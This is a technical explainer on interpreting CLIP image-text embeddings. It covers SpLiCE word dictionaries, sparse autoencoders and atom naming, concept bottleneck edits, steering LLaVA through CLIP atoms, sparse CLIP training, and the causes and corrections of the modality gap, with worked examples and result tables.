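Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, tested the hypothesis that CLIP's embeddings combine linearly by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas. They then found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that came closest to the embedding of the combined picture. With ImageNet photographs, the average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, so both images counted about equally, as the hypothesis predicts. But the best sum had a cosine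 similarity of only 0.76 with the actual embedding, leaving about 40 percent of that embedding's squared length unexplained. For two captions joined end to end, the similarity was 0.88. CLIP's embeddings therefore combine only approximately linearly, although shrinking the photographs and adding blank space may account for part of the error.

### SpLiCE: a dictionary of words

SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues propose, uses the text encoder to supply the dictionary. It needs no training and works in four steps:

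1. **Choose the vocabulary.** Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, leaving out entries whose embeddings nearly coincided with those of others. The text encoder turns each entry into an atom.
2. **Centre both sides.** Image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the joint space, which prevents a positive sum of word embeddings from matching an image. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales the results to length one.
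3. **Find the weights.** For each image, it solves

$$\min_{w\,\ge\,0}\ \lVert Cw-x\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

4. **Rebuild the embedding.** It adds the average image embedding back to $Cw$ and rescales the result to length one.

The first term in step 3 is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the weights. Finding the shortest list exactly would mean searching an enormous number of combinations. Minimizing these two terms is much easier, and it still sets most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list.

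Suppose that centred embeddings had three numbers, that the photograph of the dog on the beach had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and that the vocabulary had four words:

| Word | Invented embedding | Similarity with the photo | Weight with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| "puppy" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| "beach" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| "sofa" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

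Ranking the words by similarity would put "puppy" ahead of "beach". SpLiCE gives "puppy" no weight, because "dog" already accounts for most of what "puppy" has in common with the photo. The rebuilt embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. With $\lambda = 0.7$, only "dog" would remain. If the vocabulary lacked "dog", the list would be "puppy" (0.44) and "beach" (0.4), and the only sign of a missing word would be a drop in cosine similarity to 0.88.

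SpLiCE allows only positive weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. A negative amount of "tiger", for instance, has no clear meaning. CLIP does not place even antonyms in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding only slightly, leaving a similarity of 0.87 to the original.

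Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of about 10 to 30 concepts. These are zero-shot accuracies for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, in percent, with embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 concepts:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt embedding |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects) | 96 | 96 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67 | 66 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90 | 86 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92 | 83 |

With 512 concepts, SpLiCE matched the original accuracy on ImageNet, but the embedding itself has only 512 numbers, so such a list simplifies nothing.

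The rebuilt embeddings classify well but do not closely match the originals. By cosine similarity, the dictionary of words often rebuilt them no better than a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly information without a clear meaning, such as lighting or camera position. Gaps in the vocabulary also contribute. Many ImageNet classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that two common words cannot describe. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably.

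### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from the embeddings instead of taking them from a vocabulary. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

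The encoder, on the left, computes one score per atom. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. With $K = 2$, scores of 3.0, 0.4, 2.1 and −1.0 become 3.0, 0, 2.1 and 0. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its atom, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ plays much the same role as the average that SpLiCE subtracts.

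Training adjusts both matrices and the two $b$ vectors to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ over many images. It requires no labels, and the loss does not reward atoms for making sense to people. Researchers hope that a few atoms can reproduce a varied collection of images only if each atom captures something that recurs in them.

Some autoencoders use SpLiCE's penalty on the sum of the activations instead of TopK. This penalty shrinks the activations that remain, just as it reduced the weight of "dog" in the example from 0.8 to 0.6. TopK avoids the shrinkage but uses the same number of atoms for a plain wall as for a crowded market. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore train one autoencoder with several values of $K$ at once, a design they call a Matryoshka SAE after the nested Russian dolls:

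$$L=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $K_i$ strongest atoms and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that reconstruction in the loss. The strongest atoms have to give a rough version of the embedding by themselves, and the weaker ones fill in detail.

With 6,144 atoms for ViT-L/14, one version explained 99.3 percent of the variance in ImageNet embeddings. A linear probe gave the same answer for the reconstruction as for the original in 98.7 percent of cases. But about 17 percent of the atoms, or roughly 1,050, were active for each image, which makes the list longer than the embedding's 768 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* limited autoencoders to about 20 active atoms per image, and these autoencoders explained between 67 and 79 percent of the variance.

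SpLiCE's fixed dictionary and an autoencoder's learned one have opposite weaknesses, a contrast that *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also draws. SpLiCE's atoms come with names, but it can't find concepts outside its vocabulary. An autoencoder can, but someone has to work out what each atom means, and another training run may produce different atoms. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, a dictionary of words also gave higher zero-shot accuracy than dictionaries of the same size learned from images or captions.

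A third option is to fix the list of concepts and learn their vectors. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) did this for the T5 text features in Stable Diffusion 3.5, using about 1,500 prompts. The method could then change a character's hair colour without rewriting the prompt, although other parts of the image sometimes changed too.

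### Measuring whether an atom has one meaning

An atom is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* measures this by checking whether the images that activate an atom look alike to a separate encoder, DINOv2. Let $a_n$ be the atom's activation for image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the atom:

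$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}.$$

If only two images activate an atom, both fully, and their similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.8. A third image with an activation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others would lower the score to 0.45.

In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 people compared 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set held the 16 images that most activated one unit. People chose the set that looked more focused on one thing, and their majority choice agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90 percent when they differed most.

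These are the scores for the final embedding of ViT-L/14 and for Matryoshka SAEs trained on it:

| Units | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding's own 768 numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 768 atoms | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 atoms | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 49,152 atoms | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Even an autoencoder with no more atoms than the embedding has dimensions gives much higher scores, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. The average score is still low, and the highest scores are a poor guide to a typical atom. An atom that responds only to a handful of nearly identical photographs could score close to 1.

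The table probably also exaggerates the difference between atoms and the embedding's own numbers. Those numbers are rarely zero, so after rescaling, almost every image has a substantial weight, and each number's score is close to the average similarity of all pairs of images, whatever its most activating images show. The scores of these numbers hardly vary, which supports this explanation. The embedding's numbers are also different from the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied in CLIP's ResNets, most of which seemed interpretable.

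Atoms trained on separate image patches can be less precise. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, and found that one atom that matched a park bench was also active on the grass. Encouraging atoms to cover whole groups of related patches raised the overlap between atoms and the regions they matched from 51.6 to 59.4 percent in one layer.

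### Naming the atoms

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) names each atom after whichever of 20,000 common English words has the most similar text embedding. Atoms with names such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep" responded to matching images in four datasets. In a user study, people found the atoms' images more consistent and their names more accurate than those of CLIP's own features. Both atoms and features were less consistent when they were less similar to their assigned word.

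The vocabulary limits these names, as it limits SpLiCE. Two atoms received the name "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each atom the right name. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridges", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a famous arch bridge, and Lisbon has a famous suspension bridge. Someone who saw only the names would conclude that CLIP had recognised the cities.

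To filter out unreliable names, Zaigrajew and colleagues required a similarity above 0.42 between atom and word, a best match at least twice as strong as the second best, and no more than one concept per atom. Only 140 of 6,144 atoms passed. This undercounts the meaningful atoms, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue" and "blau", and neither can match an atom twice as strongly as the other. The 0.42 threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the word embeddings lowered the best similarities from about 0.5 to 0.2, yet over 95 percent of the concepts kept the same best atom.

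Named atoms can serve as the inputs to a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that computes scores for a set of named concepts and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. A user can then see that the model labelled a scene "junkyard" mainly because of "corrosion" and "tractor". Earlier versions often asked a language model for concepts relevant to each task, without knowing whether CLIP could detect them. Rao and colleagues instead trained one autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned images, and used the same atoms for every task. These are accuracies with ViT-B/16, in percent:

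| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR100 (small images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.6 | 41.2 | 68.7 |
| CDM, an earlier bottleneck with concepts chosen for the task | 79.3 | 52.6 | 80.5 |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 83.1 |

In these tests, the bottleneck is at most one point less accurate than the probe. This shows that the atoms preserve the information needed for classification, but their names could all be wrong without changing the accuracy.

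### Finding and removing a misleading cue

Lists of concepts can also summarise whole datasets. When Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE to CIFAR100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing-related concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, SpLiCE linked monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photographs of monarchs contained purple flowers.

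Researchers can also use these lists to edit a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe on SpLiCE's weights for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, then removed "bamboo", "forest" and a few similar concepts. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 60 percent, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell by one percentage point.

Rao and colleagues ran a more informative test. They used a version of the dataset in which every training image has a matching background, and a bottleneck with only five concepts per class. They then removed either the concepts unrelated to birds or the bird concepts themselves:

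| Image | All concepts | Only bird concepts | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Landbird on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

Without the bird concepts, the classifier still did well when the background matched the bird but was wrong most of the time when it did not. A model relying on the background would be expected to do this, so the concepts' names were accurate enough to guide the edit. The test is stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy alone, because removing random attention heads had also raised accuracy on Waterbirds.

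Edits to these lists can be fairly precise. After Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the lists for photographs of faces, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 percent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96. With linear probes, accuracy on gender fell more, by four points. Zero-shot accuracy on glasses stayed well above the 50 percent expected from guessing on a balanced test, so the remaining concepts may still carry some information about glasses.

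Adding a concept to an embedding can also show whether a classifier depends on that concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings, then strengthened individual atoms. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the classifier's predictions towards male, and strengthening "blonde" pushed them towards female. Users could check for such associations before deploying a classifier, at least for concepts with a reliably named atom.

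### Steering a language model through CLIP's atoms

Changing an atom in the image encoder can also change what a multimodal language model writes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* inserts an autoencoder between CLIP and the projector in LLaVA, sets one atom to a chosen value for every patch token, and passes the decoded result to the projector. LLaVA's weights stay the same. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as the researchers raised the value of a "pencil" atom. When they set a "knife" atom to a negative value, LLaVA's description of a cutting board left out the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

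For a broader test, the researchers asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word while they raised each of 1,000 atoms in turn. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the 16 images that most activated the atom. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. For scale, images paired with random class names scored 0.185, and images paired with their correct class names scored 0.283. Steering therefore had a clear effect on average, but this measure relies on CLIP's own similarity scores and does not measure how often steering harms the rest of an answer.

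### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse codes can label images less accurately than methods that need no dictionary. Rao and colleagues used their atoms to label images with attributes from a fixed list, such as scene attributes. The overlap with human labels was 18.3 percent, while comparing CLIP's image embeddings directly with the attribute names gave an overlap of 22.0 percent. Neither the atoms nor CLIP had been trained for this dataset.

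Reconstruction errors also affect classification. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), by Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, tested an existing autoencoder from the Prisma toolkit on a ViT-B/32. Passing the features through the autoencoder lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 57.5 to 56.6 percent on six general datasets and from 71.1 to 69.5 percent on six that require finer distinctions. The paper also cites work on language models in which probes on an autoencoder's activations had no consistent advantage over probes on the original ones. These methods do not generally make a representation more accurate, so their main benefit is that they let people inspect and edit it.

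### Building sparsity into training

Qin and colleagues avoid the reconstruction step by making CLIP's embeddings sparse from the start. They widen the final projection of each encoder 72 times, from 768 numbers to 55,296, and add a ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero. The contrastive loss stays the same. In small trials, ReLU without the extra width lowered accuracy, and extra width without ReLU did not help. Replacing ReLU with TopK or a penalty on the activations also gave worse results, perhaps because those methods made the embeddings very sparse before the model had learned much.

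They then trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, passing over the data about six times. On average only 0.66 percent of the embedding's numbers were above zero, or about 365. A lower cap on $t$, the factor that multiplies similarities in the loss, made the embeddings sparser still, for reasons that Qin and colleagues cannot fully explain. These are the results of the sparse model and an ordinary one, in percent:

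| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Zero-shot, average of six general datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Zero-shot, average of six fine-grained datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption (COCO) | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 62.7 | 59.9 |

Sparsity did not lower average accuracy in classification, but it did in retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model mostly captures the main subject of an image, whereas COCO's captions often mention several subjects. The wider projection makes the image encoder 14 percent larger, so the gains in classification may come from the extra parameters.

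The individual numbers are somewhat easier to interpret than the units of existing autoencoders. Their Clarity Score, the average similarity between images that activate the same unit, was 0.559 on ImageNet for the sparser of the two models. Two autoencoders for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the baseline for the whole dataset was 0.485. Qin and colleagues name each number after the words that activate it most in the text encoder, which works because most of the numbers respond to both images and text.

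Training from scratch also made it possible to watch concepts form. A name that fits a number at one stage of training can be wrong at a later one. One number responded at first to red fruits and assorted animals, later to rose hips, and finally to the dog rose, the plant that bears them. The name for another changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

The sparse embeddings also work in a multimodal language model, where they can steer the model's answers without a separate autoencoder. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Qin and colleagues switched off the numbers most active for the correct label and raised those for another label. The answers moved towards the new label, but strong changes to many numbers at once often produced abnormally long, broken responses. These findings may not apply to the CLIP models already in use, because their embeddings were trained without the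 sparsity constraint and may organise concepts differently.

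## Why image and text embeddings lie apart

SpLiCE has to subtract one average from image embeddings and another from word embeddings, because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the joint space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. They usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which is the length of the vector

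$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i .$$

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described the gap between image and text embeddings in *Mind the Gap*. They measured a distance of 0.82 between the two in CLIP, using 5,000 photographs and captions from MSCOCO. All embeddings have length one, so the distance cannot exceed 2. They also found a gap in models that pair text with videos or medical images.

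Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the distance between averages can be zero even when matching pairs are far apart. A given distance also indicates a clearer separation when the embeddings of each kind are packed closely together. Their alternative measure therefore compares the distance between matching pairs with the distances among images and among texts. A third measure is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Accuracy ranges from around 50 percent when the two overlap to 100 percent when they occupy separate regions. In CLIP, two of the embedding's several hundred numbers are enough to separate images from texts perfectly.

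### Why the loss tolerates an offset

Suppose one adds the same vector $c$ to every text embedding. The similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ becomes

$$x_i\cdot(y_j+c)=x_i\cdot y_j+x_i\cdot c .$$

For a given image, $x_i\cdot c$ is the same for every caption, so the ranking of captions does not change. The image-to-text half of CLIP's loss doesn't change either, because the factor $e^{t\,x_i\cdot c}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

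For a given caption, $x_i\cdot c$ can differ between images, which could change their ranking. But if the offset $c$ is perpendicular to the difference between every pair of image embeddings, so that $(x_i-x_k)\cdot c=0$, it changes neither half of the loss.

For example, suppose that a photo of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), a photo of a car has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and each caption has the same embedding as its photo. Matching pairs then have a similarity of 1 and mismatched pairs 0.64. Changing the third number of both captions to −0.8 opens a gap of 1.6 between the photos and captions and lowers the similarities to −0.28 and −0.64. The two similarities differ by 0.36 in both cases, so the gap doesn't change the loss.

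The caption embeddings in this example still have length one after the shift. In general they do not, and CLIP's similarity requires dividing each shifted embedding by its new length, $\sqrt{1+2\,y_j\cdot c+\lVert c\rVert^2}$. If $y_j\cdot c$ varies between captions, so does this length, and the ranking of captions for an image can change. The division does not affect the ranking of images for a caption, because every similarity in that ranking is divided by the same length. Even when all the new lengths are equal, dividing by them scales every difference in similarity, which has the same effect on the loss as changing $t$.

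SigLIP models also have a gap, and the learned bias $b$ in their loss can compensate for the constant shift in similarity.

### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues found that the gap exists before training, and the loss can leave it in place. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the embeddings of two random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The nonlinear functions between layers seem to be responsible, since networks without them showed little of this effect. Each set of random weights produces a different cone, so two encoders start out apart even if both receive the same images.

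Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, analyse how training changes two tight, distant clusters, one of images and one of texts. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. The push is stronger for the texts closest to the images and the pull is stronger for those furthest away, so each cluster flattens along the direction of the gap. Once the texts all share one position along that direction and the images all share another, the pull and the push along it cancel under certain conditions. Training then aligns images and texts in all the other directions. The remaining gap is perpendicular to the differences within each cluster, and the loss does not penalise such an offset.

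Another proposal is that training gets stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change improves. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) traces this idea to experiments by Shi and colleagues on a three-dimensional sphere. Liang and colleagues had found something similar. When they moved CLIP's trained image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose, and it was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. With a much smaller $t$, closing the gap lowered the loss. In a simulation with six pairs, the barrier to closing the gap appeared only when two of the pairs were mismatched.

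Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to captions containing less information than the images. A photograph may show a dog, a red collar, wet grass and a fence, while its caption mentions only the dog. The image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include, so it cannot match the text embedding exactly. This limits how similar matching pairs can become, and training can then reduce the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar. Because the loss compares images only with texts, this pushes image embeddings away from text embeddings.

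They tested this by training small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, such as colour and thickness. They kept the pictures the same and varied the captions, which named the digit and one to five of its attributes. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap became. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. The trend was the same in three models trained on real photographs, one with full captions, one with half of each caption removed, and one with three quarters removed. Separately, Char and colleagues found that larger text encoders left matching images and captions less closely aligned.

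Several groups tried to distinguish between these explanations by removing the suspected causes one at a time. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical photographs and removed the initial gap. Mager and colleagues gave two image encoders the same starting weights and trained them on differently rotated, cropped and noisy copies of the same digits.

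| Experiment | Distance at the start | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Liang: photographs and captions, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang: photographs and captions, gap removed at the start | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim: identical photographs | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mager: altered copies of digits, $t=100$ | about 0 | 0.75 |
| Mager: altered copies of digits, $t\approx 11$ | about 0 | 0.07 |

A gap can therefore form without an initial separation, and even without two different kinds of data. An initial gap can also close during training, as it did in Schrodi and colleagues' models when the captions were complete. But the starting point affects the size of the final gap, as Liang and colleagues' two runs show.

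The results for identical photographs and altered digits fit the idea that imperfect matches matter. Identical photographs can be matched perfectly, and the average embeddings of the two sets ended up close together, although a linear classifier could still separate the sets without error. The altered copies contain details that the other encoder cannot predict. Mager and colleagues argue that some wrong pairs will then score higher than the right ones, which adds roughly $t$ times the difference to the loss. When $t$ is large, training can reduce this loss by shrinking all differences in similarity, which packs the embeddings into narrow clusters. This explains the narrow clusters better than the distance between them, since two narrow clusters in the same place could have equally small differences.

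The number of dimensions also matters. When Fahim and colleagues trained CLIP on 1,000 real image-caption pairs with three-dimensional embeddings, the ordinary loss closed the gap. So, at least in three dimensions, local minima do not always prevent training from closing it. The available evidence suggests a combination of causes: the two encoders' embeddings start apart, the loss does little to bring them together, and a large $t$ combined with incomplete captions keeps them apart or separates them again.

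### The same gap with different results

Comparing existing models does not settle whether the gap hurts performance. Across 98 CLIP-type models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but accuracy was more strongly related to other differences, such as model size. Among models trained on the same dataset, smaller gaps were associated with better results in seven of ten comparisons, but few of these correlations were statistically significant.

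Experiments that start from one model are more informative. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 further on MSCOCO in several ways. One used the ordinary loss with a much lower $t$, and another added Fahim and colleagues' terms for pulling matching pairs together and spreading all embeddings out. Their own method, xNCE, includes some images among the wrong answers for an image, and some texts among those for a text. An offset between images and texts then no longer cancels out of the loss. These are the results, with accuracy in percent:

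| Further training | Distance | Zero-shot ImageNet | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.88 | 51.9 | 75.8 |
| Ordinary loss, low $t$ | 0.02 | 15.5 | 49.7 |
| Fahim's added terms | 0.12–0.15 | 43.6 | 76.3 |
| xNCE, 1 percent mixing | 0.12 | 54.0 | 75.8 |

Two methods left gaps of similar size but differed by ten points on ImageNet. The version with the smallest gap did worst on both tests, yet its features were by far the best for identifying objects in MSCOCO photographs with a linear probe. The size of the gap therefore does not determine how well a model works, and the way a method closes the gap also changes many other properties of the embeddings.

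### Zero-shot classification

The simplest correction, which needs no training, is to move the image embeddings towards the texts, the text embeddings towards the images, or both. Liang and colleagues tried this on several datasets and found small gains, some from narrowing the gap and some from widening it. Accuracy rose from 54.1 to 56.5 percent on satellite images with a smaller gap, and from 90.1 to 90.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of ten object classes, with a larger one. They chose the best shift for each dataset, so selection may explain part of these gains.

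Which side moves makes a difference. If one subtracts $\alpha g$ from an image embedding $x$, its score for class $k$ becomes

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot w_k=x\cdot w_k-\alpha\,g\cdot w_k .$$

The last term differs between classes but is the same for every image, so the shift favours some classes regardless of the image. Adding $\alpha g$ to the class embeddings instead of the image embeddings changes all of an image's class scores by the same amount, $\alpha\,x\cdot g$, so their ranking stays the same before rescaling.

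Suppose a photo of a dog scores 0.26 for "dog" and 0.24 for "wolf", and that $g\cdot w_k$ is −0.30 for "dog" and −0.36 for "wolf". With $\alpha=0.5$, moving the image adds 0.15 to the first score and 0.18 to the second, so "wolf" now scores higher, at 0.42 to 0.41. The same happens to every photo in which "dog" was ahead of "wolf" by less than 0.03.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found this pattern on ten datasets. They call it prediction-level hubness, after hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be the nearest neighbours of many others. As they moved the image and text embeddings closer together, accuracy rose slightly, then fell. At $\alpha=0.5$, where the two averages coincide before rescaling, the classes with the largest bonus from the formula tended to receive the most predictions (average rank correlation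 0.74). At the worst setting for each dataset, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and only 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, five classes per dataset received two thirds of the new errors.

Subtracting the bonus from each class's score made predictions less concentrated on every dataset and recovered part of the lost accuracy on most of them. This is good evidence that the bonus caused much of the harm. CLIPRefine, which reduces the gap by training the model further, kept or improved accuracy overall and did not concentrate predictions in the same way.

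Chowers and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the texts instead of the images. They first remove from $g$ any part that lies along the differences between the texts, which also protects the ranking when one compares embeddings by distance. Zero-shot accuracy stayed the same, as their theory predicts, but the predictions became less sensitive to noise. If noise $\varepsilon$ changes a text embedding $y$, its squared distance from an image becomes

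$$\lVert x-y-\varepsilon\rVert^2=\lVert x-y\rVert^2-2\,(x-y)\cdot\varepsilon+\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term can be larger when the image and text are further apart, so the same noise is more likely to change which text is nearest.

The benefit also held when embeddings were stored with fewer digits to save memory, and when the answers in a visual question-answering test were reworded, although rewording does not produce the kind of noise the theory assumes. The benefit under rewording is a practical advantage even if accuracy with the original wording stays the same, because CLIP-type models can lose more than six percent of their accuracy when only the caption template changes.

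### Retrieval and mixed search

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, compared four operations that researchers have all described as removing the gap. In five CLIP and SigLIP encoders, a single direction accounted for at least 94 percent of the squared distance between the averages. The first three operations change only this direction, while the fourth subtracts the full average of each kind. The table shows changes in percentage points, or in hundredths for the mixed-search score:

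| Operation | Zero-shot classification | Ordinary retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the direction from every embedding | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length one | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract the full average, then rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

Ordinary retrieval ranks only images for a text, or only texts for an image. The candidates all lie on the same side of the gap, so the gap gives none of them an advantage. Removing the gap direction therefore corrects little and can delete useful differences between candidates. Rescaling afterwards does further damage, because each candidate has lost a different share of its length and gets a different divisor. When Sharma and Saxena adjusted these divisors, average recall rose from 70.7 to 84.4 percent, close to the original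 85.1.

Mixed search ranks images and texts in one list, and a text query is usually closer to unrelated texts than to the matching image. Sharma and Saxena tested this kind of search, counting only the matching item of the other kind as correct. On a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards correct results near the top, the original embeddings scored almost 0. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.22, and subtracting the full averages raised it to 0.24. On a separate benchmark whose documents contain images, text or both, the same changes raised the score from 0.45 to 0.66 and 0.69, respectively. Deleting other directions made almost no difference in the first test, so the improvement did not come just from removing a dimension.

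Subtracting the averages was the only operation that also improved classification. One likely reason is that it removes each class name's average similarity to all images, which would otherwise favor some classes regardless of the image. But in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, the image and text distributions remained distinguishable even after their averages coincided.

### Clustering

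An offset between image and text embeddings can make clustering worse even if it leaves rankings unchanged, because clustering depends on the distances between embeddings. Suppose a cluster about dogs contains equal numbers of images and captions, and the gap is perpendicular to all other differences between embeddings. Each embedding then lies $\lVert g\rVert/2$ from the cluster's centre along the gap, which adds $\lVert g\rVert^2/4$ to its squared distance from the centre, or about 0.17 for CLIP's gap of 0.82. If the differences between subjects are smaller than the gap, a clustering algorithm will separate images from captions instead of dogs from cars.

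In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) tested this on videos with captions and sound. Moving the trained embeddings closer together raised the agreement between clusters and known categories by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed retrieval.

They also trained models with extra terms that pull matching pairs together and spread the centres of the pairs apart. On MSCOCO, this reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.03 and raised the clustering score from 13.0 to 23.6, but the share of queries whose top result was correct fell from 74.6 to 70.3 percent. Fixing the temperature had already reduced the gap to 0.12 without improving the clustering score. Part of the clustering gain on MSCOCO may therefore come from how the new terms arrange the pairs rather than from the smaller gap.

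### Comparing, averaging and swapping embeddings

CLIP's similarities are safest for ranking candidates of one kind, either all images or all texts, against a single query. The loss trains CLIP to do this, and the similarities need no correction. Image-text similarities should not be judged by the same threshold as image-image similarities. Liang and colleagues found that random pairs of photographs had an average similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's vision transformer, while matching photographs and captions averaged only 0.33 in the CLIP-type model that Grassucci and colleagues trained on MSCOCO.

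Anyone who puts image and text embeddings in one search index, clusters them together or averages them should first subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding, then rescale the results to length one. The averages should come from data similar to the data being used. Without this step, the average of a photograph's embedding and its caption's embedding lies between the image region and the text region, and clusters tend to separate images from texts. The correction still needs testing on the intended task, because a smaller gap does not guarantee a better result.

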